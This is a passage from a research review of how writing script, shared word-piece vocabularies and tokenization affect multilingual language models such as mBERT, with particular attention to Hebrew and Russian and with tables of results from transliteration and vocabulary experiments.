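| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Transfer almost disappeared when languages shared no word pieces. For Arabic and Chinese, the shared pieces with similar meanings across languages mattered most, and many of these were English words that writers had mixed into their text. These pieces made up only about a tenth of the Arabic text, but sharing them alone worked as well as sharing all pieces.

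English accuracy, however, changed by about two points at most when Kallini and colleagues removed the overlap, and it rose in three of the six pairs. English was the only language in which they both fine-tuned and tested, so their experiment shows almost no effect of overlap on quality within one language.

### Why the transfer results disagree

*Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), a study of transliteration as a way to create overlap, also notes that findings on overlap have conflicted for years. The most likely reason here is the type of model. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment of copying English in left-to-right models of the same size as those of Kallini and colleagues. With equal amounts of the two copies, the model did not connect them, and skills fine-tuned in one copy transferred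 poorly to the other, whereas K and colleagues had found almost perfect transfer between English and its copy in a masked model. The texts and training settings also differed, but masked models have the random replacements and common mask symbol that Dufter and Schütze found helpful, which left-to-right models lack.

The number of languages and their proportions also matter. When one copy supplied 90% of the text, Schäfer and colleagues' model did connect the copies. With ten copies in equal shares, each did as well as it would in a separate model trained on 1.7 times as much of that copy's text, presumably because the network was too small to hold ten separate versions of English. mBERT is a small masked model with 104 languages, so the older experiments are a better guide to it than the 2025 one. The warning from Kallini and colleagues is more relevant to today's large models, which process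 text from left to right.

### Predicting text within one language

Schäfer and colleagues also trained models on English and French books, and these models provide the best evidence on quality. They gave each language its own vocabulary of 16,000 pieces and either kept the two lists separate or merged the identical entries. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

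| Language and its share of 1.2 billion pieces of text | Model for that language alone, same amount of text | Two languages, separate pieces | Two languages, identical pieces merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 10% | 34.1 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| French, 50% | 18.4 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| English, 10% | 48.4 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| English, 50% | 25.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

Sharing word pieces helped every time, but mainly the language with little text. When French made up 10% of the training text, the model with shared pieces predicted French as well as a French-only model trained on 1.27 times as much French text. With separate pieces, the figure was 1.05 times. When each language made up half of the text, both did slightly worse than they would have alone, with or without shared pieces. The advantage for the language with less text shrank with longer training and eventually became a loss, though larger models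 gained more.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, traced where such gains come from. They trained left-to-right models on three parts Dutch to one part English, and controlled whether words spelled the same in both languages had one vocabulary entry or two. Some of these words, such as "winter", mean the same in both languages, while others are false friends, such as "brand", which is Dutch for "fire". The researchers compared how well the models predicted each word with how well they predicted a control word in the same sentence.

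Words with one entry were easier to predict than the controls whether or not the meanings matched, and words with two entries were not. Most of the benefit came from frequency, because a word with one entry is trained on text from both languages. False friends that were more common in English were easier for the model to predict in Dutch sentences. The script explanation assumes this extra training, which did no visible harm even when the meanings clashed. The test was small, with 22 English and 32 Dutch sentences, and the manipulation affected at most 4.3% of the vocabulary. The test also covered whole words rather than endings, so it doesn't show whether a shared `##s` confuses a model about grammar. Kallini and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tomasz Limisiewicz and others in which overlap helped with names and sentence meaning but sometimes hurt performance on syntactic tasks.

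### Learning agreement from another language

If a language could pick up agreement from others through shared pieces, Hebrew would be at a disadvantage on agreement, which CLAMS tests. Artetxe and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained BERT models in various languages, froze the layers and learned new English vocabulary entries for them. On Marvin and Linzen's English agreement test, ordinary English BERT scored 86.5%, while the resulting models averaged 62.7%. The Russian model did best, at 73.6%, and the one first trained on English scored only 58.2% with its new English entries. Agreement evidently depends on details of the vocabulary table that the frozen layers cannot supply, whatever language they were trained on.

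Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, directly tested how shared pieces affect agreement. "Dogs play" fits both the correct rule and a mistaken rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun, while "Dogs on the donkey play" fits only the correct one. The team trained small left-to-right models on a first language, with or without sentences like the second. They then froze the layers and continued training in English, with all such sentences removed. If the models that saw these sentences in the first language do better on the English part of CLAMS, the advantage must come from that language.

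| First language | Gain with all common pieces shared | Gain with 1,000 shared | Gain with none shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gains, measured in percentage points of accuracy, nearly vanished without shared pieces, even when both languages were English, and 1,000 shared pieces were enough to restore them. But the gains were small, since accuracy never exceeded about 61% and guessing gives 50%. On the more natural sentences of MultiBLiMP, only English as the first language clearly helped. Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn that the frozen layers make the result a poor guide to ordinary training, in which the layers keep learning. mBERT learned all its languages at once, with no frozen layers.

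### What a language alone in its script loses

Hebrew is connected to the other languages in mBERT through the digits, punctuation and Latin-script names in its Wikipedia. The Arabic results and the 1,000-piece condition suggest that a modest number of shared pieces is enough to link two languages, even in the left-to-right models, which depend on shared pieces most.

Hebrew does miss the extra training that shared words get. With 120 million pieces of French text, roughly the scale of the Hebrew Wikipedia, merging French pieces with English ones helped about as much as adding a fifth more French text. Hebrew would probably gain less even if it used Latin letters, because French has unusually many words in common with English. The difference in text between Hebrew and Russian is much larger than a fifth, yet there was no gap between their CLAMS averages.

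Hebrew's small share of mBERT's vocabulary is a more plausible handicap. The 15-language experiment is consistent with this, although it measured transfer and its gains were as large for Latin-script languages as for others.

Russian should have benefited from sharing Cyrillic with a dozen or so languages, but these experiments don't show whether it did. In every one that varied the overlap, one of the two languages was English or a copy of it. None tested Russian verbs in models trained on Russian and Ukrainian with and without their shared word pieces.

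## What happens when only the script is changed

Transliteration rewrites a text in another script without changing the language, so it comes closer than any other method to testing the effect of script alone. For example, the Russian verb пишет becomes "pishet", while the sentence's grammar, word order and content stay the same.

What such a test can show depends on when the researchers convert the text. If they convert it before training, they can train two models on the same Russian documents, one in Cyrillic and one in Latin letters. Any difference in scores must then come from the script or from the way the tokenizer splits it. If they convert text for a model that is already trained, a lower score may mean only that the spelling is unfamiliar. mBERT learned Russian from Cyrillic word pieces, but its tokenizer splits "pishet" into Latin pieces that the model learned from English, Spanish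 and other languages. Russian in Latin letters is therefore close to a new language for mBERT, and a lower score does not show whether the model would have handled Russian better if the Russian Wikipedia had always used Latin letters.

### Languages that mBERT had never seen

A language outside mBERT's 104 avoids this problem because mBERT was not trained on it in either script. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) studied 15 such languages. (This is Benjamin Muller's group, not the Mueller group behind CLAMS.) They tested mBERT on part-of-speech tagging, parsing and named-entity recognition, with and without further masked-word training on raw text in the new language. They compared it with a small BERT-like model trained only on that raw text, and with an older kind of network that uses fixed word representations.

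mBERT usually beat the older network, though in many languages only after the further training. In Uyghur, Sindhi and Sorani Kurdish it lost either way. All three use forms of the Arabic script, and Muller and colleagues suspected that this cut them off from relatives that mBERT had learned in other scripts, such as Turkish.

The researchers tested the idea by converting text in six languages to Latin letters. For Uyghur and Sorani, they used handmade rules that spell each sound the way Turkish or Kurmanji Kurdish spells it, so the letter for "sh" became "ş". They used a standard software package for the other four. Sindhi was not among the six. The table gives scores after further training on raw text.

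| Language | Original script | Test | mBERT, original script | mBERT, Latin | One-language model, original script | One-language model, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | Arabic | Parsing | 48.9 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Uyghur | Arabic | Names | 34.7 | 55.2 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | Names | 75.6 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Meadow Mari | Cyrillic | Names | 57.6 | 65.9 | 44.0 | 45.5 |
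| Erzya | Cyrillic | Parsing | 66.6 | 65.5 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Buryat | Cyrillic | Parsing | 52.9 | 51.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Mingrelian | Georgian | Names | 68.4 | 62.6 | 42.0 | 42.2 |

The last two columns are a control. Converting the text to Latin letters changed the one-language models' scores by less than three points in either direction, so Latin letters are not easier to learn from in themselves. mBERT gained up to 20 points on the same converted text, so its gain must have come from what it had already learned from other languages.

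Muller and colleagues concluded that mBERT connects a new language to the languages it was trained on in the same script. Results for Uyghur improved because Latin letters brought it closer to Turkish. Results for Mingrelian got worse because mBERT was trained on its relative Georgian in the Georgian script. Buryat also fits this explanation, since mBERT was trained on the closely related Mongolian in Cyrillic.

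Other cases fit less well. Mari and Erzya are both distant relatives of Finnish and Hungarian, and the same software converted both, yet Mari gained eight points and Erzya lost one. Their scores come from different tests, which may partly explain the difference. Sorani is related to Persian and Sindhi to Urdu. mBERT was trained on both Persian and Urdu in Arabic script, so Sorani and Sindhi each already had a relative in their own script.

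One of the supporting comparisons is also weaker than it looks because the languages differ in more than script. After fine-tuning on Finnish and Estonian, mBERT scored 40.3 on parsing Livvi, which is written in Latin script, and 18.6 on Erzya, which is written in Cyrillic. Muller and colleagues took this as a sign that script matters, but Livvi is also much more closely related to Finnish than Erzya is.

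The size of the Uyghur gain in part-of-speech tagging is uncertain because Muller and colleagues report two figures for mBERT's accuracy in Arabic script after further training, 88.4% and 77.3%, compared with 89.8% in Latin script. The figures for parsing and named-entity recognition don't conflict, but the gains only brought mBERT level with the older network, which scored 67.9 in parsing and 53.8 in named-entity recognition.

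### Russian, Arabic and Japanese in Latin letters

Muller and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested mBERT on three languages it handled well, using the same labelled examples both in the original script and converted to Latin letters.

| Original script → Latin letters | Parts of speech | Parsing, labelled | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 98.1 → 96.0 | 88.4 → 84.5 | 88.1 → 86.0 |
| Arabic | 96.4 → 94.9 | 82.9 → 78.8 | 87.8 → 80.9 |
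| Japanese | 97.4 → 95.7 | 88.5 → 86.9 | 61.5 → 55.6 |

Every score fell. Russian tagging errors rose from 1.9% to 4.0% of words, and parsing errors rose by a third. In this experiment, mBERT had no masked-word training on romanised text, the step that had produced the best Uyghur scores.

The drops in performance show how much of mBERT's knowledge of Russian depends on Cyrillic word pieces, and that romanising the text is not a quick fix. Comparing the scripts themselves requires separate models trained from the start on Russian in each script.

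### Hebrew and Arabic in one alphabet

Hebrew is the only language in mBERT written in its script, and one way to test how much this hurts the model's Hebrew is to write another language in Hebrew letters. Rom and Bar (2024), in *Training a Bilingual Language Model by Mapping Tokens*, did this with Arabic, which is related to Hebrew and builds its words in a similar way. They rewrote about 3 billion words of Arabic web text in Hebrew letters and trained a model with the original BERT design on this text and about 1 billion words of Hebrew. They trained a second model on the same text with the Arabic left in Arabic script. Both models had vocabularies of 30,000 pieces.

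The conversion lets related words share pieces. Rom and Bar used a lexicon with 435 true cognates and found at least one of them in about half the sentences of the Hebrew-Arabic collection they tested the models on.

Rom and Bar built translation systems from each model, fine-tuned them on sentence pairs about civil and legal rights, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. From Arabic to Hebrew, the model with one alphabet scored 24.97 and the model with two scored 23.97. From Hebrew to Arabic, the scores were 18.92 and 18.32. Rom and Bar also paired each model with two existing Arabic models, and the single-alphabet model scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A system built from mBERT scored only 15.59 from Arabic to Hebrew and 11.48 from Hebrew to Arabic.

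The overlap gained by conversion raised scores, but not by much. All six comparisons rest on the same two training runs, so they are not independent, and Rom and Bar reported the best of ten rounds of fine-tuning for each system. But the results may understate the benefit because the conversion was crude. It replaced letters one by one from a table, ignored the different shapes that some Hebrew letters take at the end of a word, and always kept vowel letters that Hebrew writers often leave out, so many cognates still had different spellings.

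The larger limitation is that Rom and Bar did not test Hebrew alone, so nobody knows whether the shared alphabet improved the model's Hebrew grammar.

### Russian learned in Latin letters from the start

The cleanest test of script within a single language is in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026), which trained BERT-like models of 149 million parameters on web text in six languages. For each language, one model was trained on documents in the native script and others on the same documents in Latin letters. The paper then trained two models on all six languages together, one in native scripts and one in Latin letters, with six times as much training. The scores below are averaged over five tasks, including topic classification, XNLI and finding names, and over five rounds of fine-tuning.

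| | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Vietnamese | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, native script | 81.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 74.9 |
| One language, plain Latin letters | 81.6 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Six languages, native scripts | 78.8 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Six languages, Latin letters | 78.2 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 69.3 |

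Russian did equally well in Cyrillic and in Latin letters. A second conversion tool, which uses accented letters to keep more distinctions, gave a score of 82.0. These differences are all smaller than the spread between repeated fine-tuning runs. The text also stayed about the same length, at 13.28 billion tokens in Cyrillic and 13.07 billion in Latin letters.

Converting the text to Latin script worsened results for Chinese and Japanese, because it merges the many characters that share a Latin spelling. Arabic was unaffected, and it is the closest of the six languages to Hebrew, since its script also leaves out most vowels.

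In the third row, every language lost between 2 and 3.5 points when it shared a model with the other five in native scripts. Russian lost 3.0 and Vietnamese, the only one natively written in Latin letters, lost 2.7. Putting all six in Latin letters did not reduce the loss, but Ebing and colleagues found no sign that the extra overlap did harm. The loss again looks like the curse of multilinguality, since the shared models had no more parameters or vocabulary entries than the one-language models.

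This is strong evidence that Cyrillic is not a handicap in itself, but weaker evidence about mBERT, because the experiment had no script imbalance. Each language had a comparable amount of text, and Latin script did not dominate the vocabulary. The six languages are also mostly unrelated, so overlap between their vocabularies could help little.

### When romanised training does help

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, deliberately chose related languages: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. They trained left-to-right models on all eight languages together, using native scripts for one set of models, Latin letters for another and a phonetic alphabet for a third. All the models had vocabularies of 100,000 entries. The phonetic alphabet usually gave better results than native scripts but mostly worse results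 than Latin letters.

The table gives F1 scores for their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, on XNLI and on MASSIVE, where the model sorts short requests by what the user wants. The rows marked "Latin letters only in fine-tuning" repeat Muller and colleagues' Russian experiment, in which the model learned native scripts and then had to handle romanised examples.

| | English | Polish | Russian | Hindi |
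|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI: native scripts throughout | 84.1 | 88.3 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| XNLI: Latin letters throughout | 86.7 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| XNLI: Latin letters only in fine-tuning | 84.3 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| MASSIVE: native scripts throughout | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| MASSIVE: Latin letters throughout | 86.4 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| MASSIVE: Latin letters only in fine-tuning | 79.1 | 76.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 |

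Russian gained 1.8 points on XNLI and 2.7 on MASSIVE when the model was trained on Latin-script text throughout. But English gained 2.6 and 2.4, even though the conversion leaves English text unchanged, so the improvement did not come from removing a disadvantage for Russian. One likely source is the vocabulary, which has more room for each language when it covers only one alphabet. Another is that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on examples in all eight languages at once, so examples in one language could improve results in the others. Ebing and colleagues fine-tuned and tested in one language at a time, which may be why they saw no gain.

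Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the gains did not follow the amount of overlap. After romanisation, Russian and Polish shared about as many vocabulary pieces as English and Spanish do. Romanisation increased the overlap between Hindi and Urdu much less, yet Urdu was among the languages that gained most in the smallest models. A bug in the software that built the vocabularies affected all the results, but a partial rerun without the bug changed the MASSIVE averages by less than half a point.

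Overlap from conversion did matter for transfer between languages. When small models trained only on Russian and Polish were fine-tuned in one language and tested in the other, romanisation raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 on MASSIVE and from 0.35, about the level of guessing, to 0.43 on XNLI.

When Russian was converted to Latin letters only in fine-tuning, its score fell by 10 points on XNLI and 22 on MASSIVE, a much larger drop than mBERT's. The change of script is not the whole cause, because Polish dropped 26 points on XNLI even though it is already written in Latin letters and loses only its accents in conversion.

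Romanisation had the opposite effect on GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English. The largest version tested scored 40.0 on Russian MASSIVE in Cyrillic and 59.1 in Latin letters. So romanising Russian hurts a model that knows Cyrillic but helps one that does not, which is the pattern Muller and colleagues found for languages inside and outside mBERT's training data.

### Romanised text in recent models

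Current models learned most languages in their native scripts, and they too usually do worse on romanised text. This matters because many people type that way. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) collected WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health service and found that about four in five of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters.

Khullar and colleagues asked language models to sort messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The models did worse on romanised messages, but these came from different people than the native-script messages and were perhaps about different problems. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions, into native-script and romanised versions in six languages. With the content held constant, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5,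 still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions.

Converting real romanised messages back to native script removed most of the gap with messages originally written in native script. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, compared with 78.2 on the original native-script messages, and GPT-4o's rose from 75.9 to 80.1. GPT-4o also did the converting and probably standardised irregular spelling in the process, so script may not account for the whole improvement.

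The effect of script was less consistent in *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models grasp implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Averaged over models and languages, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. But in Malayalam, Qwen3-32B scored 23 points higher with native script, while Command-A scored slightly lower with it. Script made no difference to Command-A in Hindi.

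The largest reported effect is the least reliable. *Script Sensitivity* (Rajapakse and Weerasinghe, 2026) tested 24 models on Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, and reported that perplexity was typically about 300 times higher on romanised text than on Sinhala script. Yet Pythia-410M, a small model trained mainly on English, had the lowest perplexity on Sinhala script, at 2.58. This is probably because its tokenizer splits each Sinhala letter into bytes, most of which are the same from letter to letter and so are easy to predict. Perplexity per token cannot be compared between scripts that a tokenizer splits so differently.

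These results don't suggest that native scripts are a handicap. Romanised Hindi generally does worse than Hindi in Devanagari, which is evidence against Latin letters being an advantage in themselves. However, the three studies cover only South Asian languages, not Hebrew or Russian.

### Where models keep script

Studies of the inside of models help to explain why a change of script is so disruptive. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, examined Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for units that respond mainly to one language. If $p_L$ is a unit's share of activity on text in language $L$, its entropy is

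$$H = -\sum_{L} p_L \log p_L$$

and a unit with low entropy is active for few languages. They found such units for a language in its native script, then again for the same sentences in Latin letters, and measured how far the two sets overlapped, using the same ratio that Pires and colleagues had used for word pieces.

Romanised text had a largely separate set of units. Its overlap with the units for the same language in its original script was mostly below 0.3, and its overlap with the units for English was close to zero. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the units much less. For languages in Cyrillic and several other distinctive scripts, the overlap between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7.

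Verma and colleagues selected units that differ between languages, so their method leaves out the units that all languages share. Their results therefore do not mean that models store Russian twice, once per script. When they disabled units to see which mattered for producing text, the units that stayed the same under changes of script and word order had the most effect.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the output script of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse models, and found a difference between Latin and all other scripts. They ran a model on the same prompt in Devanagari and in Latin letters, then copied the activity of individual attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) from one run into the other.

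In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, copying five heads from the Devanagari run made the model answer Latin-script prompts in Devanagari every time, while copying five random heads never did. Copying in the other direction worked in 77% of cases, and no small group of heads stood out as responsible for Latin output. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the ten most important heads, a fifth of the answers to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin script, but no answers to Latin prompts changed script. The model seems to use Latin script by default and to need a specific mechanism to override it with other scripts.

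The mechanism applies to more than one script. Attention heads identified using Arabic also switched the script of Russian output, so a request in Cyrillic for a short poem produced a Russian poem in Latin letters.

This is the closest parallel in recent models to the Latin dominance that Mueller and colleagues suspected in mBERT, but it concerns the choice of letters, and the poem was still in Russian. Gurgurov and colleagues did not measure whether the models know Russian grammar less well because Latin is the default. Their four models are also far larger than mBERT and work differently.

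### Facts that do not cross scripts

Script also affects whether a model can use in one language a fact that it learned in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models on two sets of questions about local knowledge, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery. Each question has a source language, in which the fact is most likely to appear in training text. They fitted a straight-line model of the chance of a right answer, which for the set called ECLeKTic came to

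$$P(\text{right}) \approx c + 0.999\,R + 0.121\,M$$

Here $R$ is the model's accuracy on a reading test in the language of the question, and $M$ is 1 if that language shares a script with the source language and 0 if not. The term $c$ covers differences between models and between source languages. A shared script added 12 percentage points to $R$ on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. Once the equation included script, whether the two languages were in the same family, or even the same language, made no significant difference.

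The effect is large for questions these models answered correctly less than a third of the time. The gap in raw scores was smaller, at 6 or 7 points. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledged that names from one part of the world may have no standard spelling in another script, which would make some questions harder to translate across scripts.

To test the role of names directly, they began a model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest. The larger gain on cross-script questions supports their view that models fail to match names between scripts, but adding the name closed only part of the gap. Training two of the models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about possible spellings also helped a little.

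Names may also explain why other tests show no script barrier. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) compares transfer between languages on several datasets and finds weak transfer between scripts only on ECLeKTic. The barrier seems to affect the recall of obscure facts much more than general ability in a language. A test like CLAMS, whose sentences are about farmers and senators, contains no names to match.

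## What happens when the vocabulary is replaced

Converting a text to another script changes both its letters and its word pieces. Replacing the vocabulary changes only the pieces, so it tests more directly whether mBERT's shared vocabulary contributed to the weak results in Hebrew and Russian. It also helps to judge whether those results are instead due to how the two languages build words, a third alternative to the script explanation alongside too little text and too many languages.

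### How Hebrew and Russian build words

Hebrew often separates the consonants of a root with other letters. Klein and Tsarfaty (2020), in *Getting the ##life out of living*, compare *šwmr* ("keeps") with *nšmwr* ("we will keep"), both from the root *šmr*. The letter *w* separates *š* from *m* in the first word and *m* from *r* in the second, so the two words share no fragment longer than one letter.

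Hebrew also writes short words such as "in", "to" and "the" as part of the next word. "To the White House" takes two written words, *lbyt hlbn*, which *AlephBERT* (Seker, Bandel and colleagues, 2021) analyses into five units: to, the, house, the, white. The first "the" has no letter of its own, so a tokenizer cannot isolate it by cutting the string. The four letters *btslm* can mean "in their shadow", "their onion", "in the photographer" or the organisation B'Tselem, and a tokenizer cuts them the same way whichever meaning the sentence requires.

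Russian words also carry a lot of grammar, but mostly in endings added one after another. "Book" is *kniga* as a subject, *knigu* as an object and *knigi* in the plural. Klein and Tsarfaty group Russian with Turkish as languages whose words are easy to split into stems and endings. WordPiece may still split a word in the wrong place, as when it cuts "pishet" into `pishe` and `##t`. A good enough list of pieces could fix this for Russian, but it could not capture all of the structure of Hebrew words.

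CLAMS provides little evidence for this explanation. Mueller and colleagues scored each language's morphological complexity by averaging up to 28 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, each scaled from 0 to 1. Hebrew scored highest of the five languages, followed by Russian. mBERT's accuracy fell as complexity rose (a rank correlation of −0.9), whereas the accuracy of their one-language networks tended to rise with complexity.

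Ten of the 120 possible rankings of five languages give a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, so chance alone would produce the mBERT result about one time in twelve. A bigger problem is that the two most complex languages are also the only two not written in Latin script, so the correlation fits the script explanation just as well. Separating the two explanations requires heavily inflected languages written in Latin script, such as Finnish and Turkish.

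### Tagging Hebrew words from their pieces

Klein and Tsarfaty tested how well mBERT's pieces match the units inside Hebrew words. A Hebrew word can need several part-of-speech labels. For example, *bbyt* ("in the house") combines a preposition, an article and a noun. They fine-tuned mBERT on sentences from the newspaper *Haaretz* and counted how many words it gave exactly the right combination of labels.

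| What mBERT learned from | Words with every label right (%) |
|---|---|
| Units that annotators had already separated, in training and in testing | 94.44 |
| Whole words, each piece carrying the labels of the whole word | 92.45 |
| Whole words, with the attached prefixes and the rest learned separately | 92.05 |
| Whole words, each piece carrying only the labels of the units it contains | 86.66 |
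| Separated units in training, but whole words in testing | 69.47 |

They took the drop to 69.47 as a sign that word pieces do not match meaningful units. That is surely right, but some of the drop must come from training the model on separated units and testing it on joined ones. The second row matters more for the CLAMS question. Given ordinary Hebrew text, mBERT came within two points of the version that was given the word structure. Its pieces are a poor match for Hebrew, but the network can use the rest of the sentence to recover most of the information they obscure, at least after fine-tuning.

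In one of their examples, mBERT's vocabulary has an entry for *mštrh* ("police") as the continuation of a word but not as the start of one. The tokenizer therefore cuts "to the police" into two pieces and "police" on its own into three.

Klein and Tsarfaty conjectured that a model would do better if its designers chose the vocabulary pieces by linguistic criteria before pretraining. *HeBERT & HebEMO* (2021), which introduced a Hebrew-only BERT, notes that they did not test this.

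### The same text with different pieces

Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) ran the most careful test of mBERT's own vocabulary in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* They compared mBERT with existing monolingual BERT models in nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish). In each language they fine-tuned both models on up to five tasks: named entity recognition, sentiment analysis, question answering, parsing and part-of-speech tagging.

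The one-language models usually outperformed mBERT, with the largest margins in Finnish, Turkish, Korean and Arabic. Results were close in Japanese and Chinese, and in Indonesian mBERT did better on every task except sentiment classification. Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the one-language models were also trained on more text in their language. The Turkish model was trained on over 40 times as much Turkish as mBERT.

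Russian is a cleaner case because mBERT and the Russian model, RuBERT, were trained on similar amounts of Russian text. mBERT's fertility in Russian was much higher than RuBERT's.

| Russian task | mBERT | RuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names (F1) | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Positive or negative (accuracy) | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Answering questions (exact match) | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Parsing (labelled) | 88.5 | 89.9 |
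| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 98.2 | 98.4 |

RuBERT scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher than mBERT. Its better vocabulary explains only part of that lead, since it was also trained for a long time on Russian alone. So on these tasks mBERT's poor Russian vocabulary lowered its scores by about a point at most, far too little to explain why it averages 0.68 on CLAMS in Russian and 0.91 in German. However, fine-tuning may hide a larger weakness.

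To separate vocabulary from text, Rust and colleagues then trained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, the languages where mBERT and the one-language models differed most in these two respects. All the new models learned from the same Wikipedia text for their language. For each language there were four:

- a one-language BERT trained from scratch with a dedicated vocabulary;
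- the same, but with mBERT's shared vocabulary;
- mBERT with its layers frozen and a new vocabulary table, learned for the dedicated pieces;
- mBERT with its layers frozen and a new vocabulary table, learned for its old pieces.

The last of these is a control, because relearning the table on text in one language might help even if the pieces stay the same.

With everything else equal, the dedicated vocabulary did better in 38 of 48 comparisons, though the printed scores are tied in at least four of those 38. For the one-language models, the table gives the score with the dedicated vocabulary minus the score with mBERT's, in points.

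| Task | Arabic | Korean | Finnish | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | +1.7 | +1.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Positive or negative | +0.1 | +1.6 | none | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Answering questions | +3.6 | +3.9 | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.9 |
| Parsing (labelled) | +0.4 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Parts of speech | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The last three columns are languages in Latin script, and they include the largest single gain, in Indonesian, and the largest gain outside question answering, in Turkish. These languages should have gained little if mBERT's vocabulary mainly disadvantaged other scripts. Korean gained most consistently, improving in all ten of its comparisons, and like Hebrew it is alone in its script. An isolated script may therefore bring some extra disadvantage, but Korean is only one language, and Arabic did not gain as consistently.

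The results in the table also count against the word-structure explanation. Finnish is among the most heavily inflected languages in the set, yet better word pieces barely improved its results outside question answering. Gains were a point or less in every language on parsing and part-of-speech labelling, the tasks that depend most on grammar.

Rust and colleagues also report that new pieces improved on the original mBERT in 20 of 24 cases. Averaged over the five languages, the exact-match score in question answering was 66.3 for the original mBERT, 66.4 for the control, which relearned the table for the old pieces, and 68.0 with new pieces, so nearly all the gain came from the new pieces. In labelled parsing the three scores were 81.0, 81.7 and 82.3, so about half the gain came from relearning the table.

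More text also helped. The existing one-language models, most of them trained on more text, beat the new Wikipedia-only models with dedicated vocabularies in 18 of 24 cases. Rust and colleagues concluded that the vocabulary matters about as much as the amount of text. They had picked the languages with the worst mismatches, so the effect is probably smaller in an average language. Hebrew was not among the nine languages, and none of the five tasks resembles the choice between two verb forms in CLAMS.

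### Dividing a shared vocabulary differently

A multilingual model cannot give every language a full vocabulary without becoming very large, so researchers have looked for better ways to divide one vocabulary among languages. In *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*, Chung, Garrette and colleagues (2020) worked with the same 104 languages as mBERT. They built a separate vocabulary for each language, sorted the languages into eight groups by how many pieces they had in common, built one vocabulary per group, and merged the eight. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size with a single vocabulary built from all the text together. The merged and single vocabularies each had 488,000 pieces, about four times as many as mBERT's.

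Average accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, rose from 68.0% to 70.1%. Greek gained 5.7 points and Chinese 4.6, while Russian gained only 0.3. When the model was trained to find names in English examples and then tested on other languages, scores for Hebrew and Russian moved in opposite directions.

| Finding names after English examples (F1) | One joint list | Eight grouped lists |
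|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 52.0 | 59.2 |
| Russian | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Bulgarian | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| Spanish | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Yoruba | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Urdu | 32.9 | 61.8 |

Languages with little text improved regardless of script, while languages with a lot of text mostly stayed level or lost a little. Swahili shows why script was not the issue. It uses the Latin alphabet, but the joint list still split its common word *lazima* into `la` and `zima`, because `la` is so frequent in French and Spanish. The grouped list kept the word whole.

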